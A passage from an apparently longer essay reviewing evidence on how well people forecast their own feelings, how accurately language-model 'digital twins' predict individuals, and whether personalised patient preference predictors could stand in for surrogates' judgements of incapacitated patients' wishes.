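Overestimating a feeling doesn't necessarily make someone choose badly. Suppose Maya predicts that if she moves, she will lose 20 points from missing her friends and gain 15 from better work, so staying looks better by 5. If both effects turn out half as large, staying is still better, by 2.5. But if the loss shrinks to 4 and the gain only to 7.5, moving is better by 3.5. Staying is a mistake in the second case because she overestimated the loss by a larger proportion than the gain. Wilson and Gilbert claim that people especially underestimate their recovery from bad events, which gives some reason to expect this kind of error.

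*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* gives a more favourable picture of people's ability to compare. In two studies, one using repeated surveys over days and weeks and the other a daily diary, participants could consistently tell which days or unpleasant events would make them feel better or worse than usual, and their errors about the exact level were small. Maya can probably tell that if she stays up, tomorrow will be worse than today. This doesn't show that she could compare two cities equally well if she had never lived in one of them.

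The field's gloomy reputation may also come partly from what psychologists chose to study. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reports that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles. The paper calls the idea of a general forecasting error too simple, because people sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes get it right.

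### Asking a stranger

People's mistakes about what will satisfy them support the proposal only if a machine wouldn't make worse ones, so the most relevant experiment compares people's forecasts with another source. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) makes this comparison using speed dates.

Each woman in the experiment was a student who would go on a five-minute date with one of eight men. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a profile. The profile gave his name, age, height and hometown, and his favourite film, sport, book, song, food and college class, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). The other women saw only another student's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman then predicted how much she would enjoy her own date. According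 to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the women were next shown the information they had missed, so they all went into their dates with the same information. Afterwards they rated their enjoyment on the same scale.

The women who used the stranger's rating made 49% smaller errors on average than those who used the profile. But 75% of the women thought the profile would have given the better forecast for the man they had just met, and 84% said the same about a future date with someone else.

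In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, supposedly so that a peer could classify their personality as type A, B or C. All of them would be classed as C, the unflattering type. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel if they were classed as C. The other half made the same prediction after reading only how another student had felt on getting that result, and their errors were 63% smaller. A separate group of 63 students expected the descriptions to be more useful.

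The stranger's rating in these experiments is about the simplest predictor one could build. It contains no information about the woman whose enjoyment it predicts, yet it was more accurate than her own judgement from the profile. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a machine with data about many people, and about her, could do better still. The women's preference for the profile also suggests that people might turn down a more accurate prediction when offered one.

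The speed-dating study provides only limited evidence, partly because it was small. Time and National Geographic both give 33 women, while the paper's abstract gives 25. The difference could be explained if eight women went first, one with each man, and supplied the ratings, which would leave about a dozen forecasters in each group. The forecasts were also only about enjoyment of a five-minute date, so the results are weak evidence of how well people predict their satisfaction with a marriage or a move.

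Another difficulty is that the stranger had met the man and the woman making the forecast hadn't. A woman could know her own tastes perfectly and still be unable to tell from a list of his favourites whether he was good company. The personality experiment partly answers this, because one group of students had read the description that would later upset them and still predicted their reactions less accurately than those who knew only how someone else had reacted.

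The ratings might also have influenced how much the women enjoyed the dates, since every woman saw the stranger's rating before meeting the man. A high rating, for example, could have made her enjoy his company more. This effect would bring everyone's enjoyment closer to the rating and make the forecasts that used it look better than they should. Giving both groups the same information before the date doesn't remove this problem.

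### When other people are a better guide

Gilbert et al. acknowledge the main limit of using another person's reaction to predict one's own. It works better than imagining the event when people differ little and imagination errs a lot, but worse when the opposite is true. They say there is no way to know which is more typical of everyday life (passage reproduced in Bownds, 2009, *The surprising power of neighborly advice*).

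In a simple model, a woman's enjoyment of a date is m + d, where m is the average among women who meet the man and d is how far she differs from that average. Let σ be the standard deviation of d, and suppose that d is independent from one woman to the next. Predicting her enjoyment from one stranger's rating then gives a mean squared error of 2σ², because both women differ from the average. Using the average rating of n strangers gives σ²(1 + 1/n). If σ is 10 points, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 14 points with one stranger and about 10 with a hundred. If a woman's own forecasts are typically off by 12 points, they are more accurate than one stranger's rating but less accurate than the average of a hundred. The typical error never falls below σ, however many strangers she consults, because their ratings contain no information about d.

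People seem to overestimate that difference. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) analysed 591 responses from people asked to imagine living with kidney disease for a year and predict their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people read about the illness and its treatment, some learned only that ten patients with an unnamed condition had an average happiness of 6.5, and some got both. Predictions were lowest with the description alone, higher with both, and highest with the patients' average alone, but even that last group predicted less happiness than the patients reported. Walsh and Ayton couldn't check the predictions against the participants' own experience, so they used the patients' average as the standard. This assumes that the participants would have reacted like the patients, which is part of what is in question.

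The follow-ups by Gilbert's own group are encouraging but modest. In a project report on the grants database Grantome, the investigators say they replicated their results with a Korean sample and found that friends' reactions were no more useful than strangers', although people expected them to be. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) concludes more cautiously that a stranger's reaction is sometimes a better guide than a description. A large replication by an independent group would be stronger evidence than either.

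### What only the person can supply

Almost all of this research is about feelings, and none of these experiments tested whether people know what they value. Maya could recover from an event that still matters to her. If her father had a serious fall, she might expect to be miserable for two years but feel normal after six months. A machine could correct her forecast of her mood, but it would be wrong to conclude that the fall was only a quarter as bad by her values as she had thought.

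Maya also knows things that a machine would mostly have to learn from her, such as how she feels tonight, what she has been worrying about and any plans she hasn't told anyone about.

The evidence therefore supports Premise 2 well for people's explanations of their choices and their forecasts of general mood months ahead, but much less well for their present feelings or their comparisons between ordinary days. A machine trying to improve on Maya's judgement could ask her each evening how she feels and how often she thought about her friends, then work out the averages itself. It should be more careful with her explanation of why she stayed up and her prediction of how she will feel in two years.

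## How well machines predict individual people

Suppose Maya expects to rate her life 8 out of 10 a year after moving, but when the time comes she rates it 5. One machine correctly predicted her forecast of 8, and another correctly predicted her later rating of 5. Only the second machine predicted Maya's satisfaction better than she did. Premise 3 is that a machine could track what would satisfy a person better than she does, but most research on predicting individuals tests machines of the first kind.

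### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test has the person and the machine predict the same thing. If Maya forecasts how happy she will be in a new job and the machine forecasts how long she will keep it, we can't use their scores to judge which predicts her better.

Maya and the machine also have to predict something other than the judgement being tested. If a researcher scores both forecasts against Maya's own opinion, hers is automatically correct and the machine can at best tie. Her rating a year later is also a self-report, but people report present feelings more accurately than they forecast future ones, and the later rating can show that her forecast was wrong.

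The test also needs a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone. If 70% of people who move for work are glad they did a year later, a program that always predicts "glad" is right 70% of the time without using any information about Maya. In the model from the speed-dating example, a person's enjoyment is m + d, where m is the average and d is her difference from it. A program that has learned only m may still give useful advice, but anyone could get the same advice from a table of averages.

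### Facebook Likes and personality

The best-known claim that computers can predict people well comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire measuring five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. A computer model predicted each volunteer's scores from their Facebook likes. Its predictions correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for judgements by their Facebook friends. A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions and scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

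The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Computers using digital footprints are better judge of personality than friends* (2015), adds that the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 to do better than a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227. But the friends judged using a 10-item questionnaire, which is less precise than the 100-item one. The model had also learned from other volunteers which Likes went with which scores, while the friends had no such training.

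These correlations can't show that the model knows people better than they know themselves, because the volunteers' own answers were the standard of accuracy. If Maya wrongly described herself as well organised, a model that detected her disorganisation would score lower than one that repeated her mistake.

Youyou and colleagues also compared how well personality scores from the model, friends and the volunteers themselves predicted life outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. This comparison is more relevant to Premise 3. The model's scores predicted such outcomes better than the friends' judgements did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings. This is a real advantage, but the self-ratings were just five questionnaire scores, which contain only a little of what a person knows. Maya, for example, knows whether she smokes, even though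 her conscientiousness score may be a poor guide to it.

### How to build a digital twin

More recent research mostly uses *digital twins*, language models given data about one person to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a "lossy representation", because no set of data fully captures anyone. The aim is to make the twin close enough to the person to be useful.

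Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built their digital twins from interviews. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, using a script by sociologists that began with the person's life story and then covered topics such as work, family and politics. The interviewer also made up follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To question a twin, the researchers gave a language model the person's whole transcript and the new question, and told it to imitate the person. They used the same model for everyone.

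A twin can answer correctly because the answer is already in the transcript, perhaps under a different topic, or because the model infers it. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model may infer whether they have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring answers to about four in ten.

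The other common approach replaces the interview with a long questionnaire. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans, who each spent about 2.4 hours on 500 questions over four rounds. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and classic experiments on biases, among other things.

### Accuracy compared with a person's own consistency

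Park and colleagues tested their twins on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, whereas random guessing would have matched about 27%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81.25% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' consistency gives a *normalised accuracy* of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

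A machine can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so a normalised accuracy of 0.85 doesn't mean that the machine knows 85% of what there is to know. Suppose Maya's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on her day, and she says yes four times in five. Her answers on two different days will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A machine that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18, even though it only predicts her usual answer and doesn't understand her any better than she understands herself.

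The Twin-2K-500 dataset gave similar figures at first. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, twins built from it had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation. Neither figure measures how much more accurate a twin is when it has information about the particular person.

### Testing twins on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured that gain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Each person's twin, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

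Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They also correlated the twins' answers with the people's answers on each outcome, to find out whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

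| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 achieved by a model given no information about the person. Random answers score 0.629. Once the model had the demographic facts, the extra survey answers made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. They did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.2.

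Twins can get better at ranking people without getting closer to each person's actual answer. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins that know only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with all the data might answer 3 and 5. The better-informed twins put the two people in the right order, but each is still wrong by one point. Such twins would help Maya find out whether she is more restless than her neighbour, but not how restless she is.

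Correlations can also mislead when researchers calculate them differently. Park and colleagues (2024) calculated them across questions for each person and reported much higher values. Such a correlation can be high without much knowledge of the individual. If nearly everyone agrees strongly with one statement and disagrees with another, a twin that gives the typical answer to both will produce answers that correlate with almost anyone's.

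Peng and colleagues also found consistent distortions. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. They reported using platforms such as Netflix and TikTok less than the real people did, so a twin of Maya might underestimate how much video she watches.

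Changing the language model made little difference. The team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

### More accurate twins, but not in every task

A 2026 revision of Park and colleagues' paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, reports results more favourable to twins. It uses the same 1,052 people but a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and removes 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question, the baseline needed for a fair comparison, matched 59.3% of their answers. Twins with only demographic facts matched barely more, at 60.4%. Twins with both the interview and the person's other survey answers reached 72.8%, while people answering again two weeks later matched 79.5% of their own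 answers.

The common answer alone therefore has a normalised accuracy of 59.3 / 79.5 = 0.75, so such a score can mean little by itself. But the best twins closed about two-thirds of the gap between the common answer and people's own consistency, so they must have learned something about the individuals. In a check on 200 participants, they agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a model that had no personal data 64%. Twins with only demographic facts agreed more often with the uninformed model (75%) than with the person (61%).

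Twins given the interview alone matched 69.4% of answers, and accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. A 24-minute interview might therefore predict answers nearly as well as a two-hour one.

The participants also played five games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else or contribute to a common pot. The personal data didn't improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with the most data were off by 0.29 on average, those with only demographic facts by 0.27, and a prediction that everyone would make the average choice by 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions, so there was room for improvement. Park and colleagues found that the twins chose too much like someone trying to maximise earnings. They suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand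 themselves and what values they express, without showing how those values affect what they do when something is at stake.

This would be a serious problem for a twin of Maya. She would tell the interviewer that she values sleep, and the twin would repeat this accurately in a survey but might still be wrong about what she does at eleven o'clock. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of observed behaviour, which would probably help the twin predict what she does, but not work out what she values.

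The two teams' results differ partly because of the newer model and the different scoring, but the tasks probably matter too. Park and colleagues' best twins predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey, often on related topics. Peng and colleagues asked about matters the original questionnaire hadn't covered. The money games were also unlike the interview and survey, and the two teams' results on those games look much more alike. Moving to a new city is even further from anything Maya would have told an interviewer, unless she had done it before.

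Three of the researchers on the Park paper co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

### Using the right information

If twins do best on questions like those they already have answers to, collecting data about similar choices is one way to improve them. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, tried this with 301 young adults who smoked and wanted to quit. Each used five-point scales to rate ten messages meant to help them quit. The twins received a description of the smoker and their ratings of seven messages, then predicted their ratings of the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on whether the question was about the message's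 content, coping with cravings or quitting. Language models without the smoker's past ratings were right at most 39% of the time, even when they had 23 facts about the person.

So seven ratings of similar messages helped prediction more than a fairly detailed profile did. Part of this gain may have come from learning that some people rate everything highly, which is true but doesn't help much in choosing between messages.

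Selecting the relevant information from a long record also helps. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) had digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 dataset predict whether people would buy certain products at a stated price. Their program used the answers of 20 people about 20 products to identify which parts of the questionnaire mattered. It selected two traits, spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands, and measured them with only seven survey questions. It also wrote a rule for when each trait should affect the prediction. For instance, a taste for distinctive brands should count only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly unusual.

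The researchers then tested this on 30 other people and 20 other products, for a total of 600 yes-or-no predictions. The participants had answered these questions in two rounds. With the full questionnaire, the twins were right 57.3% of the time in one round and 55.8% in the other. With the seven answers and the rule, they were right 62.3% and 62.6% of the time. Three other language models, given the full questionnaire, did not reliably do better than this.

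The improvement is real, but the twins' accuracy was still far below 85%, the rate at which people gave the same answer in both rounds. A coin flip would be right half the time, and always giving the more common answer would do at least as well.

Both studies share the problem that limited the Facebook research. The smokers judged how helpful a message would be for quitting, and the shoppers said whether they would buy a product. Smokers can be wrong about what will help them quit, and a twin that predicted their ratings perfectly would be wrong about the same messages. To predict what helps better than the smokers can, a machine would need data on who quit after reading which messages.

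### When a small error hides an average guess

A machine can have a small average error because most people are close to average. Suppose 100 people take a personality test scored from 1 to 5, and 80 of them score 3, ten score 1 and ten score 5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone has an average error of only 0.4 points. It is exactly right about 80 people but off by 2 points for the other 20. A personal prediction would be most useful for those 20.

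In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the results with the models' answers without any posts, and with values drawn from the general population. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and neither did adding more of them. The models did better for people whose trait scores were near the middle. For people with very high or very low scores, the predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other.

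The models in this study, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are much older than the one in Park and colleagues' revision, and Facebook posts probably contain less about a person than a two-hour interview. The result therefore doesn't show that current twins have this weakness to the same degree. But Park and colleagues also found that the spread of their best twins' survey answers was 87% as large as the spread of people's answers, so the weakness is smaller but still present.

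The m + d model shows roughly how much a correlation reduces error. If predictions have a correlation of r with d, and d has a standard deviation of σ, the predictions can at best reduce the typical error from σ to σ√(1 − r²). If σ is 10 points on a 100-point scale, a correlation of 0.2, similar to Peng and colleagues' average, reduces the typical error to 9.8 points. Even a correlation of 0.56, like the one in the Facebook study, reduces it only to about 8.3.

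Even with these small gains, the machine could still be more accurate than Maya, for example if its error were 9.8 points and her own forecasts were typically off by 12. But nearly all of its advantage would come from knowing how people in general react, and the average of a hundred other people's ratings would be almost as accurate. Premise 3 might therefore be true of many decisions even if machines learn little about individuals. This would be a reason to give Maya better information about what happens to people who move, but it would give little support to the idea of a machine that has worked out her own values.

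### Who will be attracted to whom

How well a particular option suits a particular person may be especially hard to predict. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) studied this in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* with two sets of speed dates. Before the dates, single people answered more than 100 questions about their traits and what they wanted in a partner. The researchers then used machine learning to predict from these answers how much each person would desire each of the people they met.

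The model explained 4% to 18% of the differences in how much people desired others overall, and 7% to 27% of the differences in how much others desired them. But it could not predict whether one person would want a particular partner more than the person's choosiness and the partner's popularity would suggest.

The dates lasted four minutes, and the model used only what people had said about themselves beforehand. A model with data on the couple's conversation might do better. The result is still discouraging for Maya, who wants to know whether this job would suit her, not just whether she tends to like her jobs and whether people tend to like this one.

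### A contest with the person's own forecast

None of these studies compared people's forecasts of their own later satisfaction with a machine's forecasts. Gilbert and colleagues' speed-dating experiment comes closer, because it compared women's forecasts with their later enjoyment, but it used one stranger's rating in place of a machine's prediction.

A university that assigns students to dormitories by lottery could run a better test. Before the lottery, each student would forecast how satisfied she would be in each building. A machine with data about her would make the same forecasts, and a third set would use the average satisfaction of last year's residents. During the year, the students would report their satisfaction on many evenings. If the machine's forecasts were more accurate than the students' but no more accurate than last year's averages, the result would show only that students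 should pay more attention to other people's experience. If the machine's forecasts were more accurate than both, they would have drawn on information about individual students that the students had failed to use themselves.

The lottery would also allow a test of the machine's advice. Among students who preferred a different building from the one the machine recommended, the researchers could compare those who got the recommended building with those who got their own choice. Each student would still live in only one building, but the lottery would assign it at random, so a large enough difference between the groups would show whether the machine's recommendations or the students' own choices worked out better. Maya's decision can't be tested this way, because she will live through only one of her options and it won't be assigned at random.

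## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose Maya's father has a stroke that leaves him in a coma, and his doctors doubt that he will ever wake up. He left no written instructions, so Maya has to help decide whether to keep him on a ventilator. In many countries, she is supposed to say what he would choose, even if she wants something else or thinks something else would be best for him. Doctors and lawyers call this standard *substituted judgment*. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, it combines a question of fact (what would the patient have decided in these circumstances, if he could?) with the moral claim that others should do what he would have decided.

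Medical ethicists have worked out an unusually detailed proposal for using a machine to predict what patients who cannot speak for themselves would want. Someone has to predict this anyway, so the only alternative to using a machine is to rely on other people's guesses.

### How well relatives predict

Surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf, correctly predict what the patient would want about 68% of the time, according to a systematic review of 16 studies, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler explain the studies' method in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Researchers described a situation, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and asked patients whether they would want a treatment such as resuscitation. They separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the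 answer. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and in several studies doctors were less accurate than surrogates.

The patients in these studies could still speak, so researchers could compare the surrogates' predictions with the patients' own answers. Nobody knows how accurate surrogates are when patients can't speak, though Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that stress and grief make them less accurate. Agreement between surrogates and patients also varies widely. In the dementia research listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, it ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that discussing treatment beforehand doesn't help, but two of the listed studies, from 1994 and 1997, found that surrogates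 were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences or heard the patient talk about their values.

A figure like 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often patients all want the same thing. A separate study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs about four imagined strokes. In one scenario the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. The researchers therefore also reported *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected if the two people's answers were unrelated, p_e:

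κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lowest kappa for any scenario was −0.02. Surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time overall, but showed little sign of knowing which patients would give the less common answer.

### Predicting from people like the patient

If the most common answer does this well, a simple rule might match the relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one based on American opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these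 scenarios were easier. Many of the scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to decide how the rule should treat words like "unlikely". Even so, the rule used no information about any patient except the medical situation.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the *Patient Preference Predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. A large survey would record people's age, religion, education, health and general attitudes, along with what they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Suppose it estimates that 90% of people like Maya's father would refuse a ventilator in his condition. On Rid and Wendler's view, Maya and the doctors could consider this prediction in their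 discussion, follow it unless she objected, or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted his values.

### A model of one patient

Maya's father might be in the other 10%. To allow for this, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Developers would build it by *fine-tuning* a language model on one person's data, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts so that its answers reflect them.

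The data for the P4 could include emails, blog posts, medical records and past treatment decisions, with permission from the patient or a surrogate. People could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses while they were well, or make a series of choices between options such as a longer life and fewer side effects. Developers could give medical data more weight by training the model on it more times. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure he would be, and how much say he would want his family to have.

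Earp and colleagues argued that a P4 would work better than group statistics for people with unusual preferences and in situations no survey had covered. Their evidence in 2024 was indirect, such as language models' ability to predict how people would rate films or answer survey questions. Nobody had yet built and tested a P4.

### The tests so far

One test used a *discrete choice experiment*, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20 with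 70.5% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In tests with different numbers of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

The 70.5% for GPT-4 and the 68% for surrogates don't come from the same test, because the patients were synthetic and had no relatives to answer the questions. The researchers still called the two figures comparable, and an earlier abstract, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, put caregivers at only 50% and concluded that GPT-4 surpassed them. In a later abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, the same team describes the 70% as accuracy in predicting average choices from data in which preferences were much alike, and says it remains unclear whether language models can predict choices that differ between individuals. GPT-4 may therefore have learned what these patients had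 in common, which is roughly what Rid and Wendler's predictor would use.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which concerns moral judgements about who should receive a transplant, offers a more direct warning. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions did little or nothing to improve their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 76% to 82% of the time, depending on the setting, so the examples contained useful information about the person that the language models didn't use. A P4 that learned only from examples in its prompt could have the same problem, though fine-tuning might avoid it.

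A prototype built by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues used other machine-learning methods and reached up to 70.6%. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report this with some satisfaction in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, because Starke and Jox had criticized the P4 as technically overoptimistic.

The highest accuracy reported so far is 81.7%, for a system called P4-DT in an August 2026 study of 12 patient–surrogate pairs. A study this small can show that people can supply the data and that the method gives sensible predictions for at least some of them. It can't measure accuracy precisely, however many questions each patient answers, because patients differ in how predictable they are. If accuracy varied between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 72% to 91%. The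 81.7% also can't be usefully compared with the 68% for surrogates, because accuracy depends on how hard the scenarios are, and surrogates reach 78% on easy ones.

A fair test compares the machine with the same patients' surrogates on the same questions, but 12 pairs could show which is better only if the difference were large. If the two were equally good, the machine would still do better in at least eight of the 12 pairs about one time in five.

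Both sides of the debate also cite Park and colleagues' interview-based twins, and both overstate what their accuracy of roughly 85% shows. That figure is normalised, while the 68% for surrogates is a raw percentage, so the two can't be compared. Earp and colleagues make this comparison when they write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

### Whether group statistics respect the patient

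Some critics would object to Rid and Wendler's predictor even if it were very accurate. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that respecting patients takes more than correctly predicting their preferences from what similar people want. If 90% of men like Maya's father would refuse a ventilator, he probably would too, but that estimate is based on other men's preferences. He might want every available treatment for religious reasons. Stephen John defends a stronger view, that others should decide using only the reasons, values and evidence the patient would have taken into account.

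Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to understand a patient's reasons. If Maya's father told her that he would refuse a ventilator, she can report this without knowing why, and nobody would accuse her of disrespecting him. This is a good answer to critics who say that a predictor must understand the patient's reasons, but a weaker one to Sharadin, because Maya would be passing on something her father actually said.

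The P4 is meant to answer the objection by using evidence about the particular patient. But to predict from his emails whether he would want a ventilator, the model has to rely on what it learned from other people about how words relate to choices. Maya does something similar when she reasons that a man who hates being helped with his shoes would hate being on a ventilator. Unless he has already answered the exact question, any prediction about him has to generalise somewhat from other people. The objection is therefore more plausible as a demand to use personal evidence where it exists than as a ban on statistics.

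Many patients don't seem to share Sharadin's worry. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people, in which 78.9% said they would want a preference predictor involved if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. Using statistics for someone who has agreed to it seems to respect their wishes. It would be wrong to use them for someone who opposes it, and the P4's defenders accept that people should be able to refuse. This leaves open what to do for a patient who never said whether they wanted a predictor used.

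*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they had decided based on what was best for the patient, so a prediction of the patient's preferences would not have helped them.

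### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if the patient's data contain relevant evidence of his own values and unhelpful if they don't. If Maya's father once wrote to his sister that he would never want to live on a machine, Maya can read the message herself. She can also see when he wrote it and whether he was joking, which is context that fine-tuning removes. If he wrote nothing relevant, the model will use patterns from its original training instead. It will then rely on group statistics, like Rid and Wendler's predictor, but its prediction will look personal and may even sound like him.

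Marchegiani proposes a *Patient Preference Retriever* instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against a treatment. The family and doctors would then judge what the passages, taken together, suggest about the patient's wishes.

The retriever seems clearly better when there are a few telling statements. But the dilemma doesn't account for evidence that is relevant only in combination. Suppose Maya's father had once made 30 choices between imaginary treatments, each trading months of life against pain or dependence. No single choice would show what he wants now, and Maya couldn't work out the pattern by reading them. A statistical model could estimate how much pain he would accept for an extra month and apply this to his present options. The neural network in the kidney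 study did much the same with 20 decisions. For data like these, a predictor is both necessary and helpful, although it needn't be a language model that has read his email.

Her worry about misleading output is harder to answer, and Starke and Jox had already raised a similar one. In a reply to critics published a month before Marchegiani's paper, Earp and colleagues treat the influence of the original training as a technical problem that different fine-tuning might reduce. They also suggest that a P4 could give reasons for people to check, such as an email in which the patient described another man's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that himself. Quoting a real email would help, but a language model can also give a convincing reason that had no effect on its prediction. A better check would be to run the same model without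 the patient's data. If it gave the same answer at least as confidently, the family would know that the prediction wasn't based on anything specific to him.

### Preferences that change with illness

A prediction based on what a healthy person wrote may not fit the same person once he is ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that only 70% of patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time. The research on affective forecasting gives one reason to expect preferences to change, since healthy people imagined that life on dialysis would be much worse than dialysis patients reported.

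Changes in patients' preferences could make a predictor much less accurate. Suppose a patient's yes-or-no preference has a 30% chance of having changed since he last expressed it, and that this is unrelated to the predictor's mistakes. A predictor that correctly predicts 81.7% of the earlier answers will match 0.817 × 0.7 + 0.183 × 0.3 = 63% of the present ones. Surrogates who are right 68% of the time will match 57%, so the predictor's lead falls from nearly 14 percentage points to under 6.

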